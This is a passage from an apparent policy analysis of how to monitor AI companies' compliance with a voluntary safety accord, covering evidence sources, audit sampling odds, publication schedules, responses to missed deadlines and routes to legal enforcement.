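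Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they provide a rough comparison. Suppose the signatories met two of the five indicators on average in September and four in February, while Microsoft and Amazon went from two to three. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, signing accounts for one of the two indicators the signatories gained.

Two companies make a very small comparison group, and they may have stayed out of the accord because their plans were different. They may also copy the signatories, which would make the accord look less effective than it was. The comparison is still worth making because it takes little effort and would show if all the companies improved at the same rate after the summer's hacking incidents.

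### Who can see what

No single source of evidence gives a monitor good access and independence at low cost.

| Source | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Potentially complete, but the company chooses what to show | Low | Low |
| Hired auditors | Deep, within the agreed scope | Moderate, since the company pays | High for the company |
| Government evaluators | Deep where a law or an agreement provides for it | High towards the company, less so towards politicians | High for taxpayers |
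| Incident reports | Limited to failures that someone noticed | Low from the company, higher from a victim | Low |
| Staff | Deep, but each person sees only a part | Mixed, since they depend on their employer | Low for the monitor, possibly very high for the employee |

Company reports are good enough for simple facts, such as whether a roadmap exists. For claims about practice, the monitor needs someone inside the company to check at least a sample. In the invented example, suppose that 3 of the 18 cells marked "met" are wrong. Checking 3 of the 18 at random gives a 44% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 6 gives a 73% chance. The checker should choose the sample after the companies have reported, so that they don't know in advance which claims will be checked.

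Checking 6 of the 18 cells deters a false claim only if a company that is caught loses more than three times what it gains from the claim. The accord sets no penalty, so the company has to lose that much through damaged trust, departing customers or legal action.

Incident reports are the best public evidence on outcomes, but a rise in early 2027 could be good news, because a company that monitors its models better will find more incidents. Recording who noticed each incident first makes the count easier to interpret. If a company finds a growing share of its incidents before a victim or journalist does, its controls are probably improving, even if the total goes up.

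Government evaluators could have the widest access. In the United States, the obvious body is the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It can question all six companies at once, which no outside monitor can do. But it reports to an administration that has presented the accord as a success and may not want to publish failures.

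Employees know most about whether a control works in practice, and they take the greatest risk in speaking about it. They also see documents that companies do not publish. According to Duball, on the day of the accord the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing, which was then done without appropriate security checks. A monitor using only published reports would probably have missed this.

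Employees may be unsure what they are allowed to tell an outside auditor, because much of what they know is confidential. The auditor's contract could remove much of this doubt by listing the subjects that staff may discuss without asking permission and naming a member of the board committee to settle disputes. The monitor can treat such a list as evidence that the auditor has enough access. The monitor should also accept anonymous information from staff, but look for a document or a second witness before changing a score, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

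### Publishing and repeating

The deadlines suggest publishing results in January, in February and every quarter after that. Each edition should include the archived text, the evidence for every cell, and the companies' replies. It should also report whether each auditor has finished a first assessment, since the companies have set no date for that.

The monitor should use the same indicators in every edition. If it must change one, it has to rescore earlier results under the new rule, or readers will mistake the new method for a change in companies' conduct. The European Commission's counts for telework and stress became hard to compare for this reason.

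### After a missed deadline

A late roadmap and a false claim about an audit are both failures, but they call for different responses.

| What the monitor finds | Reasonable response | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The company admits a delay | It publishes the reason and a new date | Its board committee |
| The company does not answer | The monitor publishes the silence and asks the task force to demand an answer | The monitor, the Super Intelligence Force |
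| A check contradicts the company's claim | The company corrects the claim and pays for a wider audit | The auditor, regulators, investors |
| An important control is missing or does not work | The company delays or restricts the model until it has fixed the control | The company, or a government with the power to order it |

Companies should be penalized less for admitting a delay than for staying silent. Otherwise they will learn to say nothing, as many did when they dropped their climate targets. A monitor can help by listing admitted delays separately and by counting a commitment as missed if the company fails to report on it for two quarters in a row.

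Legal action is most realistic against false statements. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US rules against deceptive business claims, could in principle pursue a company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one. However, Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission. State attorneys general can act if the company also broke its published safety framework. Investors in a listed company could sue if a false statement misled them.

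Nobody can sue over a missed deadline as such, and the main remaining sanction is a law that makes the promise compulsory. The companies acknowledged in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but they did not say when. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that this kind of open-ended arrangement could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

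Those involved disagree on whether more should follow the accord. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Legislators could make the threat more definite by stating what would trigger it. For example, they could announce that they will propose compulsory audits if fewer than five of the six companies reach grade 2 for auditor independence by 30 June 2027. Companies would find this hard to believe from Congress while the president opposes federal legislation. The Illinois legislature could make the same threat more credibly, because it has already voted for yearly audits from 2028 and would only need to bring the date forward.
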